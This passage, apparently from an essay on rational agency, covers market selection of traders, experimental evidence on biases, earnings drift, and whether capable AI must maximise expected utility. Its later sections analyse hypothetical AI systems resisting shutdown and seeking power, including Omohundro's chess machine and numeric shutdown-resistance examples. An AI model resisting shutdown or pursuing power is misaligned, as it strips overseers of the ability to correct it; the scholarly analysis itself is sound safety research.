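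The case for selection is stronger among investors. Suppose two traders bet against each other repeatedly on an event that has an 80% chance of happening. Ann believes the chance is 80% and Bob believes it is 50%. Each divides all their wealth between the two possible outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, as someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would. The ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the event happens and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it doesn't. In ten typical rounds the event happens eight times, which multiplies the ratio by 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9. If they start with equal wealth, Ann has about 15,000 times as much as Bob after 50 typical rounds, and a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens costs almost exactly 80.

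Blume and Easley give general conditions for this to hold. Markets must be *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every event that matters to them. The traders must be equally patient expected-utility maximisers, and the economy's total resources must stay within bounds. Under these conditions, if some traders have correct beliefs, everyone who keeps a share of the wealth in the long run has correct beliefs or comes to have them, whatever their attitudes to risk.

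### When mistaken traders survive

Even when all these conditions hold, selection may take too long to matter. If Bob thinks the chance is 75%, Ann's advantage grows by only about 7% in ten typical rounds, and she needs about 330 rounds to become ten times as rich as Bob. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) fitted a model of this kind to realistic figures and found the process "excessively slow".

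Small differences in patience can also reverse the outcome. Suppose Bob saves 99% of his wealth each round and Ann saves 98%. He gains about 1% a round on her by saving more and loses about 0.7% through his mistake, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price settles near 75. The 2008 paper found that when investors' preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate.

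Markets are also incomplete, since nobody can sell a claim on their wages in every possible future. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* (2006), Blume and Easley showed that the selection argument can fail in such markets. For example, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that traders with accurate beliefs sensibly spend now and save less, so their share of the wealth shrinks. Coury and Sciubba found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth, however patient the traders are.

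*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) describes investors who misjudge how much returns vary. They can take more risk than they mean to, earn more on average and come to own most of the wealth, but the model assumes that their trading doesn't affect prices. Blume and Easley reply that if such investors did dominate a market, prices would reflect their mistakes and accurate traders might profit from those mistakes. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) lets prices respond and still finds that less accurate investors survive or dominate under a broad range of plausible assumptions. Its model separates investors' attitude to risk from their willingness to shift spending over time, whereas standard expected utility ties the two together.

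*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) showed that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even after their share of the wealth has become negligible.

Market selection can eliminate even agents who are nearly ideal. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compared traders who update their beliefs by the rules of probability with *no-regret learners*. A no-regret learner's method guarantees that its average shortfall from the best fixed investment rule in hindsight shrinks towards zero. They proved that a trader survives only if its total shortfall stays within a constant of every competitor's. A perfect updater who considers a finite set of possibilities that includes the true one meets this condition and drives the no-regret learners out.

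But if the updater doesn't consider the true chance, even if she considers one very close to it, the learners drive *her* out. Suppose she considers only chances of 50% and 79%, and the true chance is 80%. She soon settles on 79% and then loses a little every round from then on. A learner who starts with no idea and gradually approaches 80% loses more at first, but their total losses grow ever more slowly. If those losses grow as half the logarithm of the number of rounds, the learner catches up after roughly 16,000 rounds, or about 63 years of daily trading. An error this small matters little to an investor today, but the result refutes the idea that selection always favours whoever is closest to the ideal method.

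Economists are still working out when traders with bounded rationality survive in markets. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) treats strategies as competing species and finds that survival depends on how the types of trader affect one another's returns and on which type faces higher costs. A claim that competition will make investors, companies or AI systems rational therefore has to specify what they compete for, against whom and for how long.

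### Practice and consistency

Learning might instead make people more rational. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds of the game won by whoever guesses closest to a fraction of the average guess. When the fraction was two-thirds, the first guesses averaged about 37, and nobody chose the ideal answer of 0. Many guesses were near 33, which is two-thirds of 50, or near 22, which is two-thirds of 33. These players seem to have reasoned only one or two steps ahead.

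Guesses fell towards 0 over the four rounds, so the ideal answer predicted their direction well. But Nagel found that the typical depth of reasoning did not increase. If everyone chose two-thirds of the last average, the averages would go from 37 to about 25, 16 and 11 without anyone reasoning more deeply. These players would lose their progress if the game changed, whereas people who had learned to reason like ideal agents would choose 0 at once.

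Consistency is easier to achieve than this kind of reasoning, and economists can test it by looking for choices that contradict each other. Suppose a shopper with 100 to spend buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses when bread costs 10 and cheese 20. When the prices are swapped, she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. Each basket would have cost only 80 on the day she chose the other, so both times she turned down a basket she could have bought with 20 left over. If she always prefers more to less, no stable set of preferences can explain both choices. The smallest cut to her assumed budget that removes the contradiction is 20%, so she scores 0.8 on a standard index of consistency, where 1 is perfect.

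In 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published a test of this kind on 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel that represents the general population. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The average consistency score was 0.88. People with more education or higher incomes were more consistent, as were younger people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other differences.

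This is good evidence that many people come close to having consistent preferences when the choices are simple and similar. The link with wealth fits the idea that inconsistency loses people money, though a survey like this can't show that it made anyone poorer. The survey is weaker evidence that people maximise expected utility, which requires more than consistency. In 2023, Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito reanalysed these data along with two other large experiments, and found that many people's choices were consistent with maximising *some* utility function but not with maximising expected utility.

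### Money and experience

Economists have often suspected that people make mistakes in experiments because little depends on the answers. In a 2023 study, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer more than a month's income for a good answer. They offered some students no reward for accuracy, some an ordinary laboratory payment and some the very large one.

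The tasks covered four well-known errors. One was neglecting base rates, as when someone hears that a fairly reliable test is positive and forgets that the disease is rare. Another was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The others were trusting a quick but wrong intuition and failing to reason through what would follow in each possible case. Very high stakes made the students take 40% longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and the errors did not come close to disappearing in any task.

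The students evidently tried harder, so the problem was that they didn't know how to use the extra effort. They also had to answer alone and immediately. Outside a laboratory, someone with a month's income at stake might ask a friend, hire an expert or wait. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that money alone makes individuals reason well, but weaker evidence against the claim that important decisions turn out well.

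Experience more reliably brings people closer to the ideal agent, at least in familiar tasks. People often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. John List tested this at a sports-card show for a paper published in 2003. He gave each person one of two collectors' items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since he handed the items out at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did. Dealers might have been different from the start, so List also followed collectors over time and found that trading experience itself reduced their reluctance to swap.

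But experience doesn't remove every bias. In 2005, Michael Haigh and List compared professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with students in an investment task. People usually invest less in a favourable gamble when they see its results more often, because they notice more of the losses. The professionals showed this effect more strongly than the students.

Experience can also fail to carry over when conditions change. Groups that have traded the 15-period share together a few times usually stop producing bubbles. In 2008, Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith showed that bubbles return among experienced traders if the experimenter gives them more cash and makes dividends more uncertain. The traders had apparently learned how prices behaved in one market rather than how to value a share in any market. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, argues from simulations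 that some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence and others are robust to it. What people have learned matters most for the sensitive outcomes.

### How fast prices take in earnings news

In the share model, good news takes the price from 50 to 80 at once. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015) showed that a price can adjust only partway even if everyone hears the news immediately and updates correctly. This happens when traders start with different opinions and can each invest only a limited amount.

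Suppose traders' initial estimates of the chance of approval are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each spends the same sum on either tickets that pay 100 on approval or tickets that pay 100 on rejection. Every approval ticket needs a matching rejection ticket, and the two together cost 100. At first each ticket costs 50, and half the traders buy each kind. A trial result then arrives that would raise a 50% estimate to 80%. If the approval ticket's price rose to 80, half the traders would still want each kind, but rejection tickets would cost only 20, so the traders betting on rejection could buy four times as many tickets as those betting on approval. The numbers of tickets match only when the approval ticket costs about 67, where two-thirds of the traders bet on approval. If the true chance is 80%, that price is 13 too low, and anyone who buys an approval ticket can expect to profit.

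Company earnings provide a good real-world test, because companies publish them on a known schedule and economists can measure the surprise by comparing them with forecasts. For decades, share prices responded to these surprises at once, but by too little. In 1989, Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas reported that, for American companies' announcements from 1974 to 1986, an investor who bought the tenth of companies with the best surprises and bet against the tenth with the worst would have gained about 4.2% over the next 60 trading days, before trading costs. Traders who fully acted on the news at once would have left no such gain, since the surprises were public from the first day.

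This delay, known as *post-earnings-announcement drift*, has since shrunk greatly, bringing the market's response to earnings news closer to what the model predicts. Charles Martineau's *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, published in 2022, found that prices now reflect earnings surprises on the day of the announcement, and that the drift had been absent since about 2006 except among the smallest companies.

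This may be partly because investors read the research. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. The extra returns were 26% lower in the years just after each study's data ended, when some of the original findings would have turned out to be flukes, and 58% lower after publication. They attributed the further fall to investors trading on what they had learned. Faster computers and cheaper data probably helped too. Even so, the drift took more than 15 years after Bernard and Thomas's paper to disappear from larger companies' shares, so publishing evidence of a mistake doesn't always correct it quickly.

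A few fast investors with enough money can move the price before everyone else reacts, so the improvement doesn't show that most traders are now instantly informed. Enke's findings on students give no reason to think that the rest have become better at judging evidence. The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of news. In 2023, Vitaly Meursault and colleagues measured surprises from the wording of companies' earnings calls, leaving out the reported earnings figure itself. The drift after these surprises was larger than the classic drift after surprises in the earnings figure.

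An economist can therefore defend the bridging claim for a large company's closing share price on the day it reports surprising earnings, and can ignore any delay in reading the figures. The claim is harder to defend for a small drug company whose trial report takes an expert to interpret. EntreMed's shares jumped on a story that was months old, and a model in which traders learn everything at once would still have been wrong by a factor of seven.

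## Whether capable AI must act as if maximising expected utility

Competition removes only some of the mistakes people and companies make, and often slowly. Several AI researchers have argued that a capable AI system would lose its inconsistencies much faster, because it could look for and correct them itself. They conclude that such a system will act as if maximising expected utility, however its designers built it.

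In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to behave roughly like the rational agents of economics. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he argued that an agent is worse off if it breaks the axioms of rational behaviour. He didn't want to start by assuming the axioms, because it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of them. He used *vulnerability* to mean anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

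One of Omohundro's examples was a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such bumpers, those that ignored their reflections would have had more offspring. But evolution removes only mistakes that animals have had the chance to make, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could also remove mistakes that have never harmed it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro added that the machine would have an incentive to do this "if it is not too expensive". He expected alarming consequences. He thought even a chess machine would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

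Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) develops the argument using *dominated strategies*, which do strictly worse than some available alternative. Suppose a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. His strategy is dominated because he could have saved more lives for less money. If no change in his spending would do that, he is acting as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he refuses to think of one.

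In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, divided the argument into three premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the axioms of expected utility will accept a series of trades that brings a sure loss.
- Avoidance: capable AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI system acts as if maximising expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

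Bales argues that all three are false or unsupported as they stand, but that more modest versions of them may be true.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The argument from exploitability is most convincing as a defence of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a penny each time to get a pizza it prefers. It starts with mushroom. It pays a penny for pineapple, another for onion and a third for mushroom, leaving it with the pizza it started with and 3p poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost £3, although it wanted every trade. An agent that ranked the pizzas in a consistent order would stop after two trades at most.

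Foresight doesn't make circular preferences harmless. An agent that foresaw the circle of trades could refuse one of them, but it would then keep a pizza it likes less than the one on offer. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts on the forum LessWrong as EJT, points out that such an agent can protect itself by sticking to a plan only if it sometimes acts against its preferences.

Someone who violates independence can lose money in a similar way. One example is a person who makes the common choices between £2,400 and £2,500 that violate the axiom. She starts with a 34% chance of £2,400 and pays a penny to swap it for a 33% chance of £2,500, which she prefers. The organiser then holds the draw in two stages. She has a 34% chance of passing the first stage and, if she does, a 33-in-34 chance of winning the £2,500. If she passes, she pays another penny to take £2,400 for certain instead,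 which she also prefers. Her overall chance of £2,400 is now 34%, as it was at the start, but she has lost one penny if she fails the first stage and two if she passes.

Someone who looked ahead would refuse the first swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has designed series of trades in which even agents who know every offer in advance end up worse off. However, his arguments for transitivity and independence assume that the agent can rank any two options.

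### Options the agent cannot rank

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a museum curator can have either a Roman vase or a medieval map and has no preference. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the vase with £1 added to the map. If she still has no preference, she is not indifferent but unable to rank the two, so her preferences are incomplete.

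This seems to make her exploitable. She starts with the vase and £1. Someone offers her the map in exchange for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Then someone offers her the vase alone in exchange for the map, and she accepts that too, which leaves her £1 poorer than when she started.

Thornley has proposed a rule that prevents this by forbidding her to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. When the curator took the map, she turned down the vase with £1. The vase alone is worse than that, so she refuses the second swap and keeps the map. Refusing saves her £1, and she loses nothing by it because she doesn't prefer the vase to the map. She therefore has a reason to refuse, although a defender of completeness might say that someone with no preference has none.

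The rule never forces her to act against a preference if she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she has turned down A and can now have only B or C. She prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because it is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would have foreseen that both were worse than A, so she would have kept A. No such rule is available to an agent with circular preferences.

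Some critics suspected that an agent following the rule would behave exactly like one with complete preferences. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that swaps A for B, swaps back, and then refuses to give up A for a slightly improved B, as the curator could with the vase and the map. An agent with complete preferences that willingly made both swaps would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would accept the improved B.

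Chance events are more of a problem for the rule. Suppose the curator's options depend on a coin toss. On heads, she will choose between the vase alone and the map plus £1. On tails, she will choose between the map alone and the vase plus £1. She might take the vase on heads and the map on tails, though the opposite choices would have given her the same chance of getting each object, plus £1. The rule doesn't prevent this, because whichever way the coin lands, what she takes is no worse than the option she turns down. To avoid this mistake, she has to settle on a plan before the toss and stick to it. An agent with complete preferences avoids it without planning, because nobody can value the vase at £1 more than the map and also the map at £1 more than the vase.

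Critics conclude that an agent facing many chance events would have to complete its preferences in advance. They seem right that complete preferences are more convenient here. But a capable agent should be able to make a plan and keep to it, so their argument doesn't show that capable AI must have complete preferences.

The dispute affects efforts to build AI systems that people can shut down. Thornley hopes to train systems that have no preference about when they are shut down, and he says earlier researchers considered only agents with complete preferences because they believed the exploitation argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance. If that applies to incomplete preferences, a system that has them might avoid exploitation but still lose customers to a better-performing rival.

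### A penny to avoid any risk

Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for agents who violate continuity. Suppose an agent violates it by refusing to accept any risk of disaster, however small, for a gain of £10. The agent holds a gamble that will pay £10 unless it ends in disaster. It will pay a penny to exchange this gamble for a certain £10, whether the chance of disaster is 10%, 1% or one in a billion.

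The agent got rid of a risk it cares about in return for its penny, even if the trade looks foolish. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that capable AI would avoid it. For example, a system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler could ask it for £100 to prevent this suffering, but the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would reduce the risk more.

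Some researchers want AI systems to violate these axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes systems with incomplete preferences and utilities that violate continuity, so that some values take priority over others no matter how much of the others is at stake. Bales thinks a modeller could still assume continuity for simplicity, but would have to remember that it is an assumption. Anyone who applied the model to a real AI system would have to defend the assumption.

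### Whether consistency is worth the cost

The case for expecting capable AI to avoid exploitable preferences starts from how much work developers put into making AI systems competent. They improve the systems, keep the better ones, and use AI to speed up both jobs. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this work should gradually remove them. Levine restated the argument in 2026. An agent that pays for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, also gives their actions a numerical score, although Levine notes that agents often don't adopt that score as their goal.

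Developers could also train for consistency directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses representation theorems and related results to derive penalties that developers can add to a language model's training. Each penalty is zero exactly when the model's behaviour is consistent in a particular sense, for example when some set of stable preferences could explain its choices.

Bales expects such pressures to have some effect but doubts that they will remove every inconsistency. Company boards, for example, face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote and so can run into the same cycles as an electorate. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whoever sets the order of the votes could exploit this, but boards still vote, presumably because the problem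 does little harm or voting has other advantages.

Intelligence may even make consistency harder. People violate the axioms, while researchers have found that many other animals come close to satisfying them. Bales suggests this may be because an agent that notices finer differences has more preferences to keep consistent. An agent that distinguishes three options has three pairs to compare, while one that distinguishes 100 has 4,950.

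Bales also points out that exploitable preferences do no harm until someone exploits them. The pizza seller has to know what the agent prefers, want its money and have the right pizzas. A swindler who can't find any inconsistency can still lie, make threats or take advantage of knowing more about the stock market. This is a good reply to warnings about swindlers, but it doesn't account for Omohundro's bird, which wore itself out without anyone exploiting it. Inconsistent preferences can make an agent waste its own resources, and this seems a stronger reason to become consistent than the risk of being exploited.

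Making an AI system consistent takes effort that developers could instead use to teach it about finance, which might protect its money better. Exact maximisation is also intractable unless the agent works with a very coarse picture of the world. Acting *as if* maximising may be no easier, because whatever process produces the right choices must have solved the same problem.

An AI system might also have reasons not to make its successor consistent. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and trains a successor that avoids this cycle by preferring A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which makes things worse by the original system's preferences.

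AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that must roughly hold before the possibility of loss changes an agent's preferences. The agent must detect the inconsistency in its preferences, which may involve how a great many of them fit together. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must then treat the loss as a reason to change its preferences, rather than accept it because each trade was good. Finally, it must be able to change them. People who control the agent could make the change instead, if they meet similar conditions.

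In his essay, Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He adds that if a powerful machine lacks the computing power to correct some inconsistency, people probably won't be able to see it, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine as consistent. This is a good reason not to bet against such a machine, but it is less helpful for predicting what the machine will do, because an inconsistency that nobody can find may still affect its choices.

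### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if an AI system acted exactly as if maximising expected utility, people could not predict its behaviour from that fact alone, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The agent that bought three pizzas may have wanted pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, and thought 3p a fair price for the variety. Similarly, an airline doesn't swindle a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back, even though she has spent money to end up where she started.

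Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Let the utility of a history be 1 if the agent does exactly what it would actually do at every point in it, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, and any other behaviour has an expected utility of 0. Even a creature that just lies twitching on the ground is maximising expected utility in this sense. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that the axioms don't imply *goal-directed* behaviour, which is roughly behaviour that consistently makes some favoured outcomes more likely.

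Exploitation arguments therefore need an assumption about what the agent cares about. Yudkowsky states this assumption in his essay's examples. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and an orange. She has lost 3 apples for nothing if she wants fruit and doesn't care about the trading itself. Other defenders measure waste in resources such as money and energy, or apply the argument only to agents that try to bring about outcomes in the distant future. With these limits, the arguments rule out a good deal of behaviour, but anyone applying them to an AI system must also show that it cares about the resources or the distant future.

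Bales suggests two ways to find out what a capable system's utility function might be. Researchers could study present-day systems, if later ones will descend from them, or they could argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. But he also wonders whether the expected-utility model would add much once someone knew that much about a system's goals. Training a system to be consistent doesn't determine what its goals are. As *Revealed Rationality* points out, a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing aims that its developers don't share.

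Thorstad raises a similar difficulty for Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect themselves. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but an agent can have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to a system, and resisting shutdown raises its chance of finishing from 50% to 90%. Resisting is then worth 0.4, minus the value the system puts on doing what its users ask. A system that values this at 0.1 will resist, and one that values it at 0.5 won't. Both are maximising expected utility, so predicting which will resist requires knowing their goals and how much weight they give each one.

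### A force towards having goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but people who worry about AI need to know what is likely. The axioms can make some kinds of behaviour more common than others without ruling any out.

She also argues that a system isn't consistent just because an outsider can explain its behaviour as consistent. Its consistency depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. The assistant might have preferred this series of deals. But if its aims are to get the user a good membership and save them money, and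 it has weighed these aims differently each time, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

An agent's internal conflicts can help us predict its behaviour, even though some people would say that it has no preferences apart from that behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, if the processes inside an AI system conflict, we can expect its behaviour to change when something resolves the conflict.

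Grace expects a system to become more goal-directed as it removes inconsistencies from its preferences. Suppose an agent sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for 10 blue balls. It loses 5 blue balls every time it does both. If it removes this inconsistency, it will probably settle on a rate in between, such as 12, rather than come to value a particular sequence of trades. It will then pursue much the same things as before and waste less.

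This is a good answer to the claim that the exploitation argument has no bearing on behaviour. But it relies on the system having something like preferences, and Grace admits that she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. People still violate independence after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases.

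Some defenders of expected utility think this debate pays too much attention to individual axioms. They say researchers study goal-directed AI because they want machines to achieve goals and worry about machines with bad ones. They consider expected utility the right tool because theorists have built so much on it, including much of game theory, control theory and learning theory. In their view, critics should show where that work goes wrong and offer something better. Thornley denies that he is quibbling. He says that people relied on the exploitation argument for a long time, and that giving it up allows researchers to try incomplete preferences as a way of keeping AI under control.

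The success of the wider theory is a good reason to model goal-directed AI as maximising expected utility. But it doesn't show that any particular AI system fits the model, just as the usefulness of the share-price model doesn't show that traders read the news instantly.

### Agents that predict

Levine thinks the utility model has a serious drawback in assuming unlimited computing power, and also describes a model from neuroscience in which the agent is an *active predictor*. This agent can hold only beliefs of some simple kind. For example, it might treat 50 yes-or-no facts as independent, so that it needs only 50 probabilities and not one for every combination. After an observation x, the agent chooses the belief q, among those it can hold, that has the lowest *free energy*:

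F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact belief) − log(probability the agent had given x)

KL measures how far q is from the exact belief, which is the one the rules of probability would give, and it is zero if they match. The second term doesn't depend on q, so a lower F means that q is closer to the exact belief. The agent can compute F without working out the exact belief, so this method takes less computation.

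The agent's goal is also a probability distribution, g, over the observations it would like to receive. The agent prefers plans with a low value of:

expected total of −log g(x) − information the agent expects to gain

Suppose g gives a probability of 90% to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. Using natural logarithms, feeling warm scores 0.11 and feeling cold scores 2.30. Ignoring information for now, if the agent is 95% likely to feel warm with a coat, wearing one has an expected score of about 0.22. If the agent is 50% likely to feel warm without a coat, going without has an expected score of about 1.20. The agent picks the plan with the lower score, so it puts on the coat.

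An expected-utility maximiser whose utility for each observation was log g(x) would do the same. But a maximiser values information only for its later use, which takes a lot of planning to work out. The predictor values information for itself, which saves computation but may lead to odd choices. For example, on its last step it would still give up a little warmth to learn something it could never use.

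Levine's alternative shows how an agent with limited computing power could pursue goals without maximising expected utility exactly. It doesn't make the agent easier to predict for an observer who doesn't know its goals, because a modeller can choose g as freely as a utility function.

### What both sides could accept

Both sides could probably accept a weaker claim. If an AI system already has preferences about outcomes, harmful inconsistencies in them will tend to disappear when its developers, its users or the system itself can find them and easily remove them. Bales thinks that exploitability is likely to bring AI systems at least somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face. Omohundro had already said that the incentive to make such changes applies only when they do not take too many resources.

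Suppose an AI system buys fuel for a delivery company. The weaker claim supports a prediction that the system will stop paying fees to switch from one supplier to another and back again, because the company's accounts will show the waste and someone can retrain the system. The claim doesn't support a prediction that the system will have complete preferences or resist being switched off. To predict that, someone would need evidence about what goals the system has besides buying cheap fuel.

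## What theorems about optimal agents imply for trained AI systems

Some researchers have tried to predict what AI systems will do without knowing their goals, by proving that most goals lead to the same behaviour. Others have proved that an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must have learned how its world works. Both kinds of theorem are about agents that are optimal or fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. Applying either kind to a trained system requires a further claim linking that system to the agents in the theorem, and the evidence needed for this claim is very different for each kind.

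### Useful for almost any goal

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would protect themselves. His thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the second half of this thesis doesn't follow from the first, since an agent may have other goals that weigh against pursuing them. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

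### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a reward. They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

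V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good gets that state's reward forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there gets the highest of three random numbers, which averages 3/4.

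A warehouse robot might have four possible final outcomes: shutting down, sitting at its charger, sorting parcels and sweeping the floor. If the outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the best one requires the robot to stay on.

The argument also works with fixed values. If they are 10, 6, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by this kind of count. They start with any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favour each action. "Most" reward functions favour staying on if, whatever the original rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

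The proof takes any rearrangement that makes shutdown best and swaps the rewards for shutdown and sorting, which makes sorting best. Different rearrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many make sorting best as make shutdown best, and others make charging or sweeping best. The same argument applies whenever one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus something more, and in this sense keeping options open tends to be optimal.

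The shutdown result also requires the agent to care about the long run. The robot might have to go through a corridor to reach the other three outcomes. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is better half the time. If it cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, it ignores the corridor and stays on three times in four.

But seeking power isn't optimal by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move to the lower-power state is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the other move is a detour for most of them.

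### Agents that are not optimal

An optimal agent knows how to use every option it has, so measuring power by what such an agent could achieve can be misleading for real agents. Turner and colleagues note that some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win it. In their example, one room offers two outcomes that are easy to reach, and another offers three, two of which require the agent to pick the right action from an astronomical number. With random rewards, an optimal agent has more power in the second room, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that has only explored at random will probably know just one outcome in the second room, which gives it a power of 1/2 there, so it does better in the first.

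The ranking of states by power can stay the same if an agent falls only slightly short of optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to agents whose results are always within a fixed amount of the best possible. Suppose an optimal agent has power 0.75 in one state and 0.5 in another. If a real agent's power is at most 0.1 lower in each state, it has at least 0.65 in the first and at most 0.5 in the second. If its power could be 0.3 lower, the order might reverse.

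In 2022, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the counting argument needs only a decision procedure that someone can *retarget*, not an optimal one. Retargeting roughly means changing a setting, such as the reward function, so that the procedure steers towards a different outcome. Suppose the warehouse robot picks the best outcome 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It still stays on three times in four, as does a robot that always picks at random. The figure doesn't depend on how well the robot chooses, because it comes from treating the four outcomes alike.

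This makes the theorem more general. It can apply to a trained system that is quite incompetent, but only on the assumption that training is no more likely to make the system value shutdown than anything else. That assumption is the weakest part of the case for applying the theorem to trained systems.

### Which goals training produces

Turner and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. They wrote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

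Thorstad questions why rearrangements of an agent's values matter, since the agent acts on the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those values the other way round, which would be one reason for the rearrangement to matter. Being able to blackmail or murder her as well adds rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

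Suppose instead that training reliably makes the robot in the warehouse example value shutdown at 0.9 and leaves the other three values random between 0 and 1. The chance that another outcome beats shutdown then falls from 75% to 27% (1 − 0.9³).

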